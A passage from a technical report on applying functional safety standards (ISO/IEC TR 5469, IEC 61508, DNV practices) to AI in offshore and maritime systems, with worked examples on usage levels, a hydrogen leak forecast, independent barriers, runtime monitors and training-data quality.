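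A note under A2 adds that the evaluation can change with the role of the diagnostic. For example, the valve from the previous sections, tested yearly, had a probability of failure of 0.0044, above the limit of 0.0025 that applied with the learned controller. If a diagnostic model revealed at least 43% of the hidden failures as soon as they arose, the valve would meet that limit without extra tests. The team would then depend on the model to reach its safety target, even though the model never closes a valve. Safety would depend much less on the same model if the crew used it only to order spare parts in advance.

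Level B covers AI that engineers use only while they develop the safety-related system, such as an offline support tool. The difference between B1 and B2 is again whether automated decisions are possible, but this is hard to apply to a tool that never runs on the platform. B1 probably covers a tool whose output becomes part of the function that makes decisions, such as a language model that writes the shutdown logic. B2 would then cover a tool that sorts hazard records or drafts a test plan. Many petroleum companies may encounter Level B first, given the early uses that Markussen and colleagues expect.

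Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The example in TR 5469 is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often the safety system has to act. The learned pressure controller belongs here, because it let the pressure run away twice as often. Level C also includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction, as long as the risk stays acceptable when the AI fails.

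Level D covers AI that is outside the safety function and has no impact on it because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". TR 5469 mentions sandboxes and hypervisors, which stop one program from disturbing another on the same computer. A tool that suggests when to overhaul the platform's crane would normally be at level D. But if the tool also suggests testing the shutdown valve every two years instead of every year, and the crew agrees, the valve's average probability of failure doubles. Level D then no longer applies, however well the software is separated.

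### Three technology classes

To assign a technology class, the team first selects the properties the safety function needs to be dependable, which vary by application. TR 5469 names several factors to consider, including how transparent the AI's decisions are, how complex its environment is, how well it resists manipulated inputs and how mature the technology is.

A technique is in class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. The straight line fitted to pump data in the first section is a likely candidate. In class II, existing standards ensure only some of the needed properties, but the team can identify additional methods for the rest, such as extra verification and validation. In class III, existing standards are not enough, and no known methods can ensure the remaining properties.

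The classes therefore describe what is known about a technique more than the technique itself. A type of network leaves class III when somebody finds a method that works for it. The same type can also be in class II at one plant and class III at another because, according to TR 5469, the additional methods are more effective in some applications and at some usage levels than in others. While the document was still a draft, two German occupational safety researchers objected to this approach in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They argued that the class ignores the features of the technology and the usage level ignores how dangerous the application is.

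A component can qualify for a better class if a well-understood scientific relationship connects its inputs and outputs. The model can then be transparent and reasonably complete, and TR 5469 treats its compatibility with safety requirements as demonstrable. If the phenomena are too complex for such a relationship, the model may be neither transparent nor reasonably complete. The pressure in a separator follows known physical laws, so the platform team has a better starting point than a team whose camera has to recognise people on deck.

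One component can also contain elements of different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code and therefore in class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be in class II or III. A supplier who advertises a "class I" product may be referring to the libraries, so the approver should ask about the trained model.

For techniques that existing standards cannot cover directly, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages. Reynolds & Moore, a firm that trains safety engineers, lists the stages as data acquisition, knowledge induction (the learning itself), and processing and output generation. The team chooses the properties required at each stage. For the pressure controller, these might be enough high-pressure records in the data, a correct response to those records after training, and a command that reaches the valve in time.

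### What the combinations allow

The table restates the matrix in TR 5469, with the platform examples added.

| Usage level | Example on the platform | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Network that closes the inlet valve | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
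| A2 | Model that detects a sticking valve | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| B1 | Language model that writes shutdown logic | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| B2 | Tool that sorts hazard records | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
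| C | Learned pressure controller | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| D | Planner for crane overhauls | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Possible |

The entries for A1 to C are identical. The additional requirements for class II are supposed to differ by level, and a network that closes the valve should need more of them than a tool that sorts records, but TR 5469 does not list them. The team has to work them out from existing standards and from the later clauses on properties, testing, mitigation and processes. An annex gives some examples.

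TR 5469 limits its class III entries to the time of publication, January 2024. They are still strict for development tools. A language model that writes shutdown logic is at B1 and probably in class III, because nobody can yet name methods that would, on their own, make its output dependable enough. A sensible way round this is to give the tool no safety credit and have engineers treat its code as a draft, reviewing and testing it under IEC 61508 as they would a colleague's.

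Only level D allows the AI to keep learning during operation. At every other level, developers must finish training before the system goes into service, because tests lose their value if the AI's behaviour keeps changing afterwards. Learning during operation would also reinforce common cases, which TR 5469 warns can make a model neglect rare but critical ones. A pressure controller, for example, would process thousands of hours of steady pressure data for every upset. Developers may still collect new data, retrain the model offline and test the new version before installing it.

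The boundary between levels C and D is therefore the most important in the table. Developers have a strong incentive to claim level D, because they then do not have to determine the technology class and may let the model learn in service.

### Forecasting hydrogen leaks during bunkering

A design from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, dated October 2026, depends on this boundary. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system for bunkering (fuelling) ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen burns at concentrations between 4% and 75% in air, needs very little energy to ignite, and has no colour or smell. The design concerns leaks in the tank connection space, a closed room on board where the gas can build up.

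When the sensors detect hydrogen above the lower flammability limit of 4%, an emergency shutdown automatically stops the pumps and closes the valves. A shutdown is expensive and is the last barrier before a possible catastrophe, so the crew would prefer to deal with a leak earlier. The sensors show only the current concentration. A simulation of the gas flow could show where the hydrogen will go, but one run takes hours and a leak develops in seconds.

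The AI system uses two models in sequence. The first estimates how fast hydrogen is escaping. It consists of seven small neural networks, each trained from different random starting values. Each network receives the readings of 29 sensors at three successive moments, plus 15 calculated quantities such as the highest concentration and how fast it is rising. The estimate begins when any sensor passes 0.9% hydrogen and is final after ten seconds. The system averages the seven outputs to get the leak rate, and a wide spread between them suggests that the estimate may be unreliable.

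The second model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range of likely values with each prediction. It forecasts the hydrogen concentration at a given position in the room, even where there is no sensor, using the time, the leak rate and the position's three coordinates. Flehmig and colleagues started with all 31 combinations of these five inputs and kept the 12 most influential. The resulting model is small enough for an engineer to inspect before use, but perhaps not during a leak.

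No public data exist for leaks in a ship's tank connection space, so Flehmig and colleagues used data from a rectangular channel 5.8 m long with one open end. The dataset covers 22 experiments and ten simulations, six of which repeat experiments, leaving 26 different leaks at rates of up to 1.27 grams per second. After trimming, the dataset has about 182,000 sensor readings. Each leak went entirely into either the training data or the test data, so the models could not score well merely by recognising a leak from training. The final test of the second model used 14,694 readings from only four experiments.

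The first model's average error in the leak rate was 0.052 grams per second. The second model's average error in the concentration was about 1.8 percentage points by volume when it received the true leak rate. In a real leak the true rate is unknown, and when the second model used the first model's estimate instead, its average error rose to 2.5 percentage points.

Flehmig and colleagues consider this acceptable and compare the second model's accuracy with that of the sensors, which is one percentage point. The flammability limit, about 4% hydrogen, is a harder test. If the forecast is 3% and the average error is 2.5 points, the operator cannot tell whether the air will become flammable. Hydrogen averaged 10% in the test readings, so much of the test covered air that was already flammable. The error for readings near the limit may be smaller or larger than the average.

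The forecast includes a range that shows the operator how uncertain it is. Flehmig and colleagues rejected a version of the second model whose ranges were too narrow and often missed the true value. In the version they chose, the 95% ranges contained 99% of the test readings, so they are wider than necessary, which is safer than being too narrow. But the ranges averaged about 13 percentage points wide, and a range that wide can easily include both harmless and flammable air.

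The system is weakest on large leaks. The dataset contains few leaks above 0.8 grams per second, and above 1.0 the first model severely underestimates the rate. The second model then forecasts too little hydrogen when the danger is greatest. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend manual supervision above 1.0 grams per second. But if the system underestimates a large leak, it may not detect that the leak has passed this threshold. Disagreement between the seven networks might reveal the error, as might a planned monitor for unfamiliar inputs that has yet to be developed.

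The system only gives advice. As the forecast approaches 4%, the display recommends measures such as slowing the transfer, ventilating the room or starting the sprinklers, and the operator decides whether to take them. The emergency shutdown has a conventional logic unit and acts on the measured concentration, regardless of the forecast. According to Flehmig and colleagues, the shutdown must reach the required safety integrity without relying on the AI. They call their results a proof of concept and do not regard the system as ready for use on ships.

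Flehmig and colleagues also ask whether the system could later be approved on its operating record. Safety standards allow this for some conventional software as "proven in use", if the supplier documents the conditions of use, shows a low enough rate of dangerous failures and analyses any differences between the previous and new applications. They propose treating the training data, which currently cover 26 leaks in one channel, as the documented conditions of use. They accept that test scores cannot replace experience in operation.

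### Why level C fits the forecast better

Flehmig and colleagues assign the system to level D and describe this as their own interpretation of TR 5469. They argue that the AI only advises and is not part of the safety function, and that a fault in it cannot prevent the shutdown.

The AI is separate from the safety function, but level D also requires that it have no impact on that function. In the example under level C, a change in the demand rate is an indirect impact, and the forecast is meant to change that rate. Flehmig and colleagues want operators to act before the hydrogen reaches 4% and "thereby avoid" the emergency shutdown.

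Flehmig and colleagues want operators to be trained in reading the forecast, and advise them to trigger a safety measure when it is very uncertain. This weakens the argument that the operator, not the AI, changes the demand rate. Separate electronics cannot block the AI's influence, because it reaches the shutdown system through the operator and the hydrogen in the room.

Level C fits the forecast better than level D, because TR 5469 places AI that adds risk reduction and is not critical if it fails at level C. A better argument for level D is that the forecast can only help, since there are fewer shutdowns if it works and the shutdown acts as it always did if it fails. But that is not certain. An operator who would slow the transfer at once on seeing the sensor readings climb might wait if the forecast is that the concentration will stay below 4%.

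At level C, the models could not learn in service. Flehmig and colleagues mention that online updating could be useful at level D, but they left it out of this design. They did not assign a technology class, and for level C they would need to show that both models are in class I or II. The Gaussian process has a fair chance of qualifying because engineers can inspect its 12 terms. The neural networks are harder to defend until someone shows that the safeguards catch their underestimates of large leaks. If an approver put them in class III, TR 5469 would offer no way to justify them at level C.

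The greatest practical difference is in the target for the shutdown system. Suppose that, without a forecast, a leak reaches 4% once in five years, and that the owner can tolerate a failed shutdown once in 10,000 years. The permitted probability of failure is then 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band. If the forecast helps the crew stop three out of four leaks in time, the demand rate falls to 0.05 a year and the permitted probability rises to 0.002, which is in the less demanding SIL 2 band.

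If the owner installed the SIL 2 system to save money and the forecast then stopped helping, for example because the leaks were large, the shutdown would fail once in 2,500 years, four times as often as the owner can tolerate. Level C gives the approver a reason to ask which demand rate the target assumes. The safe choice is to assume 0.2 demands a year, the rate without the forecast. The forecast would also be a poor basis for a lower target because it uses the shutdown system's own sensors, so a sensor fault could give both wrong readings.

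Reclassification would leave the physical design almost unchanged, because the shutdown system must already be sufficient without the AI. It would mainly add work on the two models and a rule against learning in service.

### The specification that is to set requirements

For class II, the matrix in TR 5469 refers to an "appropriate set of requirements" but does not provide them. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply them. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 will give guidance, alongside the requirements in Part 1 and the examples in Part 3.

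ISO and IEC first planned a single document that combined requirements and guidance. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a record from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), shows that they deleted that project on 6 May 2024. Genorma lists Part 1 as a new project from the same day. Splitting the document should help approvers see which sentences a developer must follow and which are advice.

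The scope covers the same situations as the usage levels: AI within a safety function (level A), AI that helps engineers produce safety functions (level B), and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, where the AI will usually be at level C or D. For level B, DIN's summary of Part 1 adds the verification of safety functions to the design and development that TR 5469 covers, so a team that uses an AI tool to check its shutdown logic would also come under the specification. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions an appendix in the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Such rules could replace the makeshift practice of giving the tool no credit.

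According to BSI, Part 3 will also discuss how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The specification will apply to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and will cover machine learning in particular detail.

Kindermann (2025), *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, described the direction of the joint working group of AI and functional safety experts just before it met in Sydney in October 2025. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, acknowledged that some experts want only light rules where the required risk reduction is below SIL 1. But he wrote that developers often "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He would ask them for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works.

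If the group follows this direction, it will partly fill a gap in the draft third edition of IEC 61508, which excludes systems that need less than SIL 1. This could affect, for example, the hydrogen forecast, which has no SIL of its own but which an operator may act on during a leak.

In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still referred to TS 22440 as a committee draft. That month, Reynolds & Moore offered a two-day course in Boston on how to design safety systems with it. In the course notice, the provider calls TS 22440 "the first international standard" of its kind and promises that it lets organisations deploy AI confidently, but adds in a disclaimer at the end that the course uses a draft and that the content may change. The topics include the three stages, the classification of AI technology, failure modes specific to AI, and a life cycle for AI within the usual safety life cycle,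 so much of TR 5469 has evidently survived in the draft.

The vocabulary is changing, however. In June 2026, Reynolds & Moore announced a webinar on the relationships between "SWTC, AUL, AISC, and AIP" in the draft, without spelling out the abbreviations. SWTC probably stands for software technology class, a term that IEC uses in the draft of IEC 61508, and AUL may stand for AI usage level. AISC and AIP are too ambiguous to guess. A team that classifies a component today should record its reasons along with the grade, for example "level C because the forecast changes how often the shutdown has to act", so that it can translate the grade when the final definitions appear.

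October 2024 slides from the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) show how the specification could become a European standard with an annex that links it to legislation, and then a harmonised standard. The specification has to be published before this can happen.

### How DNV grades new technology

DNV's public descriptions of its AI practices include no scale like the usage levels. Under DNV-RP-0671, the team explains in its argument how close the AI is to a safety function, rather than assigning a letter grade. This is more flexible but makes projects harder to compare.

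DNV does have a grading scheme in DNV-RP-A203, its older practice on technology qualification. The scheme grades each part of a system by how proven the technology is and how familiar the conditions of use are, from category 1 (no new technical uncertainty) to category 4 (demanding new challenges). The hydrogen forecast would probably be in category 4, because both the technology and its use on ships are new. A conventional shutdown valve with decades of service in the North Sea would be in category 1, even though lives depend on it.

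The DNV category cannot replace the usage level because it measures novelty, not the effect a failure could have on a safety function. Operators on the Norwegian shelf will often need both, since Havtil's guidelines name DNV-RP-A203 for new technology. If a component has a high DNV category and a usage level of A1, A2 or C, the team should plan for a long qualification or look for a simpler technique.

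## Setting the safety target and placing independent barriers

Nobody can calculate how often the learned pressure controller will make a dangerous error, so a team that tries to prove the controller itself safe will have little evidence to show an approver. The team can instead assume that the controller will sometimes fail dangerously and show that the platform stays safe when it does. Norwegian offshore regulation starts from the same assumption. Havtil's memorandum on barriers, quoted by Markussen and colleagues, states that failures and accident situations will occur "regardless of the efforts made" to build a robust solution, and that barriers must then deal with them.

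### Four strategies for faulty software

Industries have long had to use software that nobody can prove correct. Markussen and colleagues describe four strategies for managing such software and expect them to be useful for AI as well.

The simplest measure is to restrict operations so that a fault does less harm. If nobody may enter the area below a moving crane, a wrong command from its learned controller may still drop a load, but not on a person. The restriction does not protect the equipment or the sea.

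Independent safety functions, such as the separator's shutdown system, shut the process down when a controller drives it out of its safe range. If measurements such as pressure, temperature and load fully describe that range, the team can argue that the controller's errors do not affect safety, because the shutdown responds to an unsafe value whatever caused it. The team should still train the controller to keep away from the limits, or it will cause unnecessary shutdowns.

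Some processes cannot be stopped safely. A floating drilling rig uses computer-controlled thrusters to stay above the well (dynamic positioning), and without thrust it would drift away while still connected. Both this system and the ballasting system, which moves water between tanks to keep the rig level, need an independent control function that can take over. Operators often have to start the backup, so the team must show that operators will notice the fault in time. If operators also have to steer by hand, the team must show that they can do so in all operating conditions.

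The remaining strategy is to build the control function itself to a high level of integrity. The risk reduction then has to come from the supplier's development process, which covers everything down to the operating system. IEC 61508 calls the result a continuous safety function. Markussen and colleagues consider this by far the most demanding of the four strategies.

Aviation, rail and car manufacturers need high-integrity control because the other strategies cannot reduce the risk enough if a critical control function fails in the worst way. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and its passengers cannot keep out of the danger zone. A train can stop, but the signalling that controls when it stops has to keep working. These industries can also spread development costs over many identical systems, whereas the controller for one platform may never be used elsewhere.

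On a gas platform, closing a valve usually makes the process safe. Suppliers in oil, gas and shipping therefore combine restrictions, shutdown systems and backup controllers, and approvers expect ordinary control functions to fail from time to time. Companies that build AI into critical car functions usually have experience with high-integrity control, but few people in Norway do. The successful use of AI in cars is therefore weak evidence that a platform supplier could also use it successfully in critical functions.

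### What the last barrier has to achieve

The team needs a target before it can choose barriers. Havtil requires companies to define the risk they accept but leaves the numbers to them, so two operators can set different targets for the same equipment. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, since replaced, notes that many countries accept the principle that companies should add protective measures until the cost becomes disproportionate to the reduction in risk (IEC, 2003). Suppose the platform's owner tolerates one separator rupture in 10,000 years, a target ten times stricter than the one in the earlier examples.

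The calculation starts with the controller's failure rate, which the team cannot choose freely. According to Markussen and colleagues, the standards that Havtil's guidelines name require the team to assume at least one dangerous undetected fault every 10 years for a control function not developed to a SIL. IEC sets the limit at 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. The 10-year figure gives 0.1 faults a year.

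Suppose a separate high-pressure alarm then alerts an operator, who can reduce the flow from the wells using valves that the shutdown system does not use. Markussen and colleagues report that the standards recommend a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a barrier that a human has to activate. A factor of 10 reduces the frequency to 0.01 a year. The automatic shutdown has to reduce it further to 0.0001 a year, so it needs a factor of 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100. It may fail no more than once in 100 demands, which is the lower edge of SIL 2. A shutdown function that only just meets this limit has no margin, so the team should choose one well inside the SIL 2 band.

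The lowest rate the team may claim is 0.1 faults a year, and it needs evidence to support that claim. According to Omron's *Do control systems that place demands on a safety related system*, a summary of IEC guidance, IEC 61508 requires an adequate demonstration that the control system achieves the assumed rate. If dangerous faults occur at a steady average rate, 30 years of operation without one would support the claim with 95% confidence. Ten identical controllers could accumulate those 30 years in three, but the evidence would cover only the conditions they met. The learned controller in the earlier example let the pressure run away 0.4 times a year, and at that rate the shutdown would need a risk reduction factor of 400.

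Without barriers, the controller itself would have to limit dangerous failures to 0.0001 a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This rate is at the strict end of SIL 3, and no recognised method could show that a neural network meets it.

Without the operator's factor of 10, the shutdown would need a factor of 1,000, at the lower edge of SIL 3. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action once in 10 demands. It accepts that a company may reduce this to once in 100 by taking exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. But an owner cannot simply replace equipment with training. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (2020), an alarm function that claims a factor above 10 counts as a safety instrumented system that includes the operator, and the relevant good practice is then IEC 61511.

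The team also risks counting the operator twice. HSL (2016), the regulator's laboratory, points out that the British definition of a basic process control system includes the operator's actions. If operators run the separator from the controller's own screens, the assumed rate of one fault in 10 years may already include their help. The team should claim a further factor of 10 only if the operator gets the alarm from separate equipment and has enough time to respond.

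Backup controllers may count for less risk reduction than people expect. IEC limits the risk reduction factor to below 10 for a control system not built to IEC 61508 or IEC 61511. If an operator has to switch to the backup, the operator and the backup must both work. If each fails once in 10 demands, the combination fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, which gives a factor of about 5.

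### When one fault defeats two barriers

Multiplying risk reduction factors is valid only if the barriers fail independently. They do not in a common-cause failure, where a single cause disables several barriers. Suppose the controller and the shutdown system share a pressure sensor that sticks at 60 bar. Because the reading stays low, the controller lets the pressure rise and the shutdown system does not act. IEC warns that such a fault creates a demand that the safety system may be unable to respond to. It allows control and safety functions to share such a device only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

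Suppose that 5% of the controller's dangerous faults, or 0.005 a year, come from the shared sensor. The shutdown cannot help with these. If operators have another gauge and deal with nine out of ten of them, 0.0005 ruptures a year remain. The other 95% of faults cause a rupture only if both barriers fail, which adds 0.000095 ruptures a year. The shared sensor accounts for 84% of the total, which is almost six times the target.

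| Design | Ruptures a year from the shared sensor | Ruptures a year from other faults | One rupture in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors | 0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Shared sensor, operator has another gauge | 0.0005 | 0.000095 | 1,700 years |
| Same design, shutdown system ten times more reliable | 0.0005 | 0.0000095 | 2,000 years |
| Shared sensor also supplies the operator's alarm | 0.005 | 0.000095 | 200 years |

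Making the shutdown system ten times more reliable barely helps, because it receives the same wrong reading as the controller. Even a perfect shutdown system would meet the target only if the shared sensor caused no more than 1% of the controller's faults. The owner would do better to buy a second sensor with its own connection to the vessel.

Separate sensors can still fail together. IEC tells designers to ask, for example, whether the deposits that plug a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors. HSE notes that systems may also share power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel. If one technician calibrates both pressure sensors against the same faulty gauge, both will be wrong. Markussen and colleagues add that a manual override is not an independent barrier if it runs on the same hardware as the AI.

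### Protective designs around a learned component

A team can also catch errors inside the control system, before the shutdown has to act. Clause 10 of TR 5469 describes several designs for this. It presents a robust architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to improving the AI alone.

In one design, a monitor checks the network's inputs, outputs or internal activity and, if something looks abnormal, switches to a simpler, conventional backup controller or turns the power off. The backup may be less efficient, but engineers know how to verify it.

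The monitor is the weak point because a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and a monitor that looks for low confidence will miss it. Simple limits on the inputs can also miss unfamiliar combinations, such as a pressure and a flow that are each within the range of the training data but never occurred together in it. The monitor may itself use AI, but the team then has to justify how independent it is of the network it checks.

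Another design, sometimes called a safety cage, leaves the network in control but limits its commands. A conventional function calculates an acceptable range and blocks any command outside it. If the range is too narrow, the system mostly follows the limits, and the network brings no benefit. If the function only checks each command separately, it can miss a series of acceptable commands that together bring the process to a state from which it cannot recover in time.

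For example, suppose that the pressure must stay below 80 bar, can rise by at most 0.5 bar per second, and is controlled by a valve that takes 10 seconds to close. The pressure could rise by another 5 bar after the supervisor reacts, so the supervisor must act by 75 bar. For more complicated cases, control engineers can use a barrier function, a quantity h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. Here, h could be 80 bar minus the current pressure, minus the most it could still rise while the valve closes. The supervisor permits only commands that keep h at or above zero. The guarantee depends on the model of the plant, so the supervisor will act too late if the pressure can rise faster than the engineers assumed.

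A team can also run several networks and take the majority output. If three networks are each wrong in 1% of cases, independently, the majority is wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If a tenth of each network's errors instead come from a gap in the training data that makes all three wrong at once, the majority is wrong in about 0.12% of cases, four times as often. Different random starting values do not fill such a gap. The seven networks in the hydrogen forecast had different starting values, but all were trained on data with few large leaks.

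TR 5469 suggests making redundant systems more diverse by using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. It also suggests using tests and simulations to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. This is hard to show convincingly because the simulations cover only situations that somebody thought to include.

### Unsafe states that raise no alarm

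A shutdown triggered by pressure works even if nobody notices the problem. Many other barriers need a person to activate them, and Markussen and colleagues expect that detecting problems will often be the main challenge in using AI safely. A network given a situation missing from its training data may produce an output as usual, without reporting a fault.

Suppose a machine-learning drilling adviser recommends a fluid pressure that is slightly too low, and the driller follows the advice using an ordinary control system. The two systems are technically independent, and the driller could use the control system to correct the pressure. But if no alarm sounds, that correction depends on the driller knowing enough about the well to recognise that the advice is wrong.

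People are poorly suited to this task. Markussen and colleagues summarise research showing that operators who supervise automation can end up "out of the loop", becoming less alert and tending to assume that all is well and that the system is right. When it fails, they have to work out what is happening while trying to regain control. The more capable and reliable the system is, the less likely operators are to take over in a critical situation. A good operating record can therefore strengthen the case for the controller but also make the operator a less effective barrier if the controller fails.

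Small deviations are particularly hard to see, which is a problem when the process runs close to its limits, as it is likely to do under a controller designed to raise production.

The operator's factor of 10 is also harder to defend when there is no alarm. HSE's definition of an alarm function that reduces the risk of a major accident includes a sensor and an alarm as well as the operator's response. A silent fault triggers no alarm, so the team should give the operator no credit in the calculation unless it can show how the fault becomes visible.

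To improve the design, Markussen and colleagues recommend studying what operators have to do and giving them the information they need for it. In an urgent situation, that means a few essential values and short, clear suggestions. Operators can sometimes compare the AI's advice with results from a tool that does not use AI. Those who have to draw conclusions from raw measurements usually benefit much more from knowing the process deeply than from knowing how the AI works, so training them on a simulator of the separator may do more for safety than adding a display that explains the network.

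Human intervention can also make things worse. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

### Detecting unsafe states automatically

Because human detection is unreliable, Markussen and colleagues propose that the petroleum industry explore ways to detect unsafe conditions caused by AI automatically. This could be expensive, because automatic activation may need more types of sensor and more advanced logic than a button that an operator presses. An owner who adds AI to a controller might therefore have to upgrade the safety system as well. They also suggest that AI might one day supplement humans in activating safety functions that only humans activate today.

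Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a simulated car. A neural network detected pedestrians in camera images, and the monitor, a small conventional program, checked the network's output against a written rule. For any pedestrian within 30 metres, the network had to report a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the computing time the network needed.

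In 100 normal runs the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed silently in 31, and the monitor detected 29 of those failures. In one case, glare made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking nearby had disappeared. In the two failures the monitor missed, the network classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and no rule covered that error.

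The result is promising but would justify little credit in a barrier calculation. Missing two failures out of 31 corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 15. But with so few failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 21% at the usual 95% confidence level, which gives a factor below 5. Yang and Wang also identified the network's failures using the same rule that the monitor checks, which makes a high detection rate easier to achieve. They calculate that the true rate of false alarms could be up to 3.6%. At that rate, unnecessary shutdowns would be very costly for an offshore operator.

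The two misses also show the limits of monitoring the AI's own output. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that no real pedestrian may be classified as a statue, but the monitor cannot apply it without another way of knowing that the object is a pedestrian. The separator's shutdown system avoids this problem by measuring the dangerous pressure directly. A team that wants automatic detection should therefore look first for a physical quantity that indicates the danger, and then add a monitor of the AI's output.

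### How much each document relies on separation

According to Omron, a control system can stay outside the safety requirements of IEC 61508 if the team keeps it separate and independent from every safety-related system, identifies all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and demonstrates an assumed failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour. For a neural network, the team can list what the output could do to the plant, such as opening a valve too far, closing it too late or leaving it stuck, because it cannot list everything that might go wrong inside the network. If the team claims a lower failure rate, the controller becomes safety-related and has to meet the standard itself.

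In DNV's advice to Havtil, Markussen and colleagues focus on independent barriers, which they consider in many cases a far easier way to manage AI risk than proving an AI solution safe in isolation. They also recognise that this approach stops working at some point as automation increases, because more control functions have to work continuously and their faults become harder to detect independently. The petroleum industry is then moving towards the situation in aviation without aviation's experience. Havtil's memorandum also states that companies are expected to have both a robust solution and barriers, so barriers do not make a poor controller acceptable.

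TR 5469 gives separation less weight. It accepts a conventional safety function as protection for equipment under AI control, but separation exempts the AI from additional requirements only at level D, and the pressure controller is at level C. If the controller's network is in class III, the matrix offers no adequate methods, even with an independent shutdown system in place.

An approver who follows DNV's reasoning could accept a controller that the matrix in TR 5469 would not support. For now, the argument from barriers is stronger in practice, because TR 5469 contains no requirements and a properly separated controller can stay outside the scope of IEC 61508. This could change if TS 22440 turns the matrix into requirements, so a team that expects the controller to run for many years should also collect evidence about the network itself.

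## Gathering evidence about data and model

Nobody wrote down what the pressure controller's network should do, so evidence about it has to begin with the recordings used to train it. The platform team also needs evidence about the training and about the finished model on the computer that will run it. ISO, IEC and DNV have all published documents on gathering this evidence. Some contain measures and others contain duties for managers, so they overlap less than their titles suggest.

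### From a property to a pass mark

TR 5469 organises this evidence by its three-stage principle: data acquisition, knowledge induction and processing. The principle supplements the life cycle with a view based on the data.

For each stage, the team chooses the properties it needs, relates each property to a topic, picks methods that address the topic, and derives acceptance criteria from the methods. The table applies these steps to the separator. All its entries are invented examples, because TR 5469 provides the steps but leaves the team to set the numbers.

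| Stage | Property | Topic | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The data contain dangerous pressure rises | Completeness | Count the recorded events for each cause in the hazard analysis | At least 300 separate events for each cause |
| Knowledge induction | The network responds correctly to them | Robustness | Test on events kept out of the training data | No failure in 300 events for each cause |
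| Processing | The command reaches the valve in time | Response time | Measure the delay on the platform's own computer | At most one second in every test |

The time limit is easy to defend because the pressure can rise by 0.5 bar per second, so a one-second delay can use up half a bar of the margin below 80 bar. Connecting 300 events to a rupture rate is much harder, because the connection depends on statistics and on how closely the tests resemble operation. The team still has to make that connection. Under TR 5469, an overall argument shows that the criteria agree with the risk the owner would accept from any technology.

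### Finding what is missing from the data

A network cannot learn about events missing from its data, and it may learn imperfectly from the data it has. Markussen and colleagues report that companies frequently have plenty of data on normal operation but little on faults, accidents and abnormal states, which are often what they want the AI to predict or detect. If the separator's pressure rises out of control once in five years, a ten-year archive contains about two examples. Even those may be of little use if the archive keeps one value a minute, because the pressure can climb 30 bar between two records.

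The steadier a controller holds the pressure, the fewer disturbances later recordings will contain, which makes the shortage worse. This is an example of what Markussen and colleagues call feedback loop bias, in which a model's output affects its later input data. Developers can add synthetic data, but repeatedly training on AI-generated data may make the results converge and become useless (model collapse). For the separator, a simulator based on known physics is a better source, if someone compares it with real disturbances.

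The ISO/IEC 5259 series, whose first four parts appeared in 2024, provides names for such defects. ISO/IEC 5259-2 covers 23 characteristics of data quality. The team can judge some of them, such as accuracy, one value at a time, but has to judge others, such as balance, diversity and representativeness, across the whole data set. For example, a pressure sensor read once per second produces 31.5 million values a year. If all of them were correct but none were high, the data set could score perfectly for accuracy and still contain no examples of dangerous pressure for the controller to learn from.

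ISO/IEC 5259-3 sets requirements for managing data quality but defines no detailed process, methods or metrics. The team can take its measures from Part 2, but it has to decide how many high-pressure events the data for a separator must include. Part 2 became a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 5259-2, in 2025. Its Estonian catalogue entry lists no related directive or regulation, so it probably does not give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

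DNV's *Assurance of data quality management* (2023), numbered DNV-RP-0497, treats data like a physical asset that a company owns and maintains, such as a ship or a rig. It contains one framework for measuring data against criteria that suit the context and another for measuring the capability of the organisation responsible for the data. It also suggests a risk analysis for deciding which defects to deal with first. It does not detail how to check data in a particular context.

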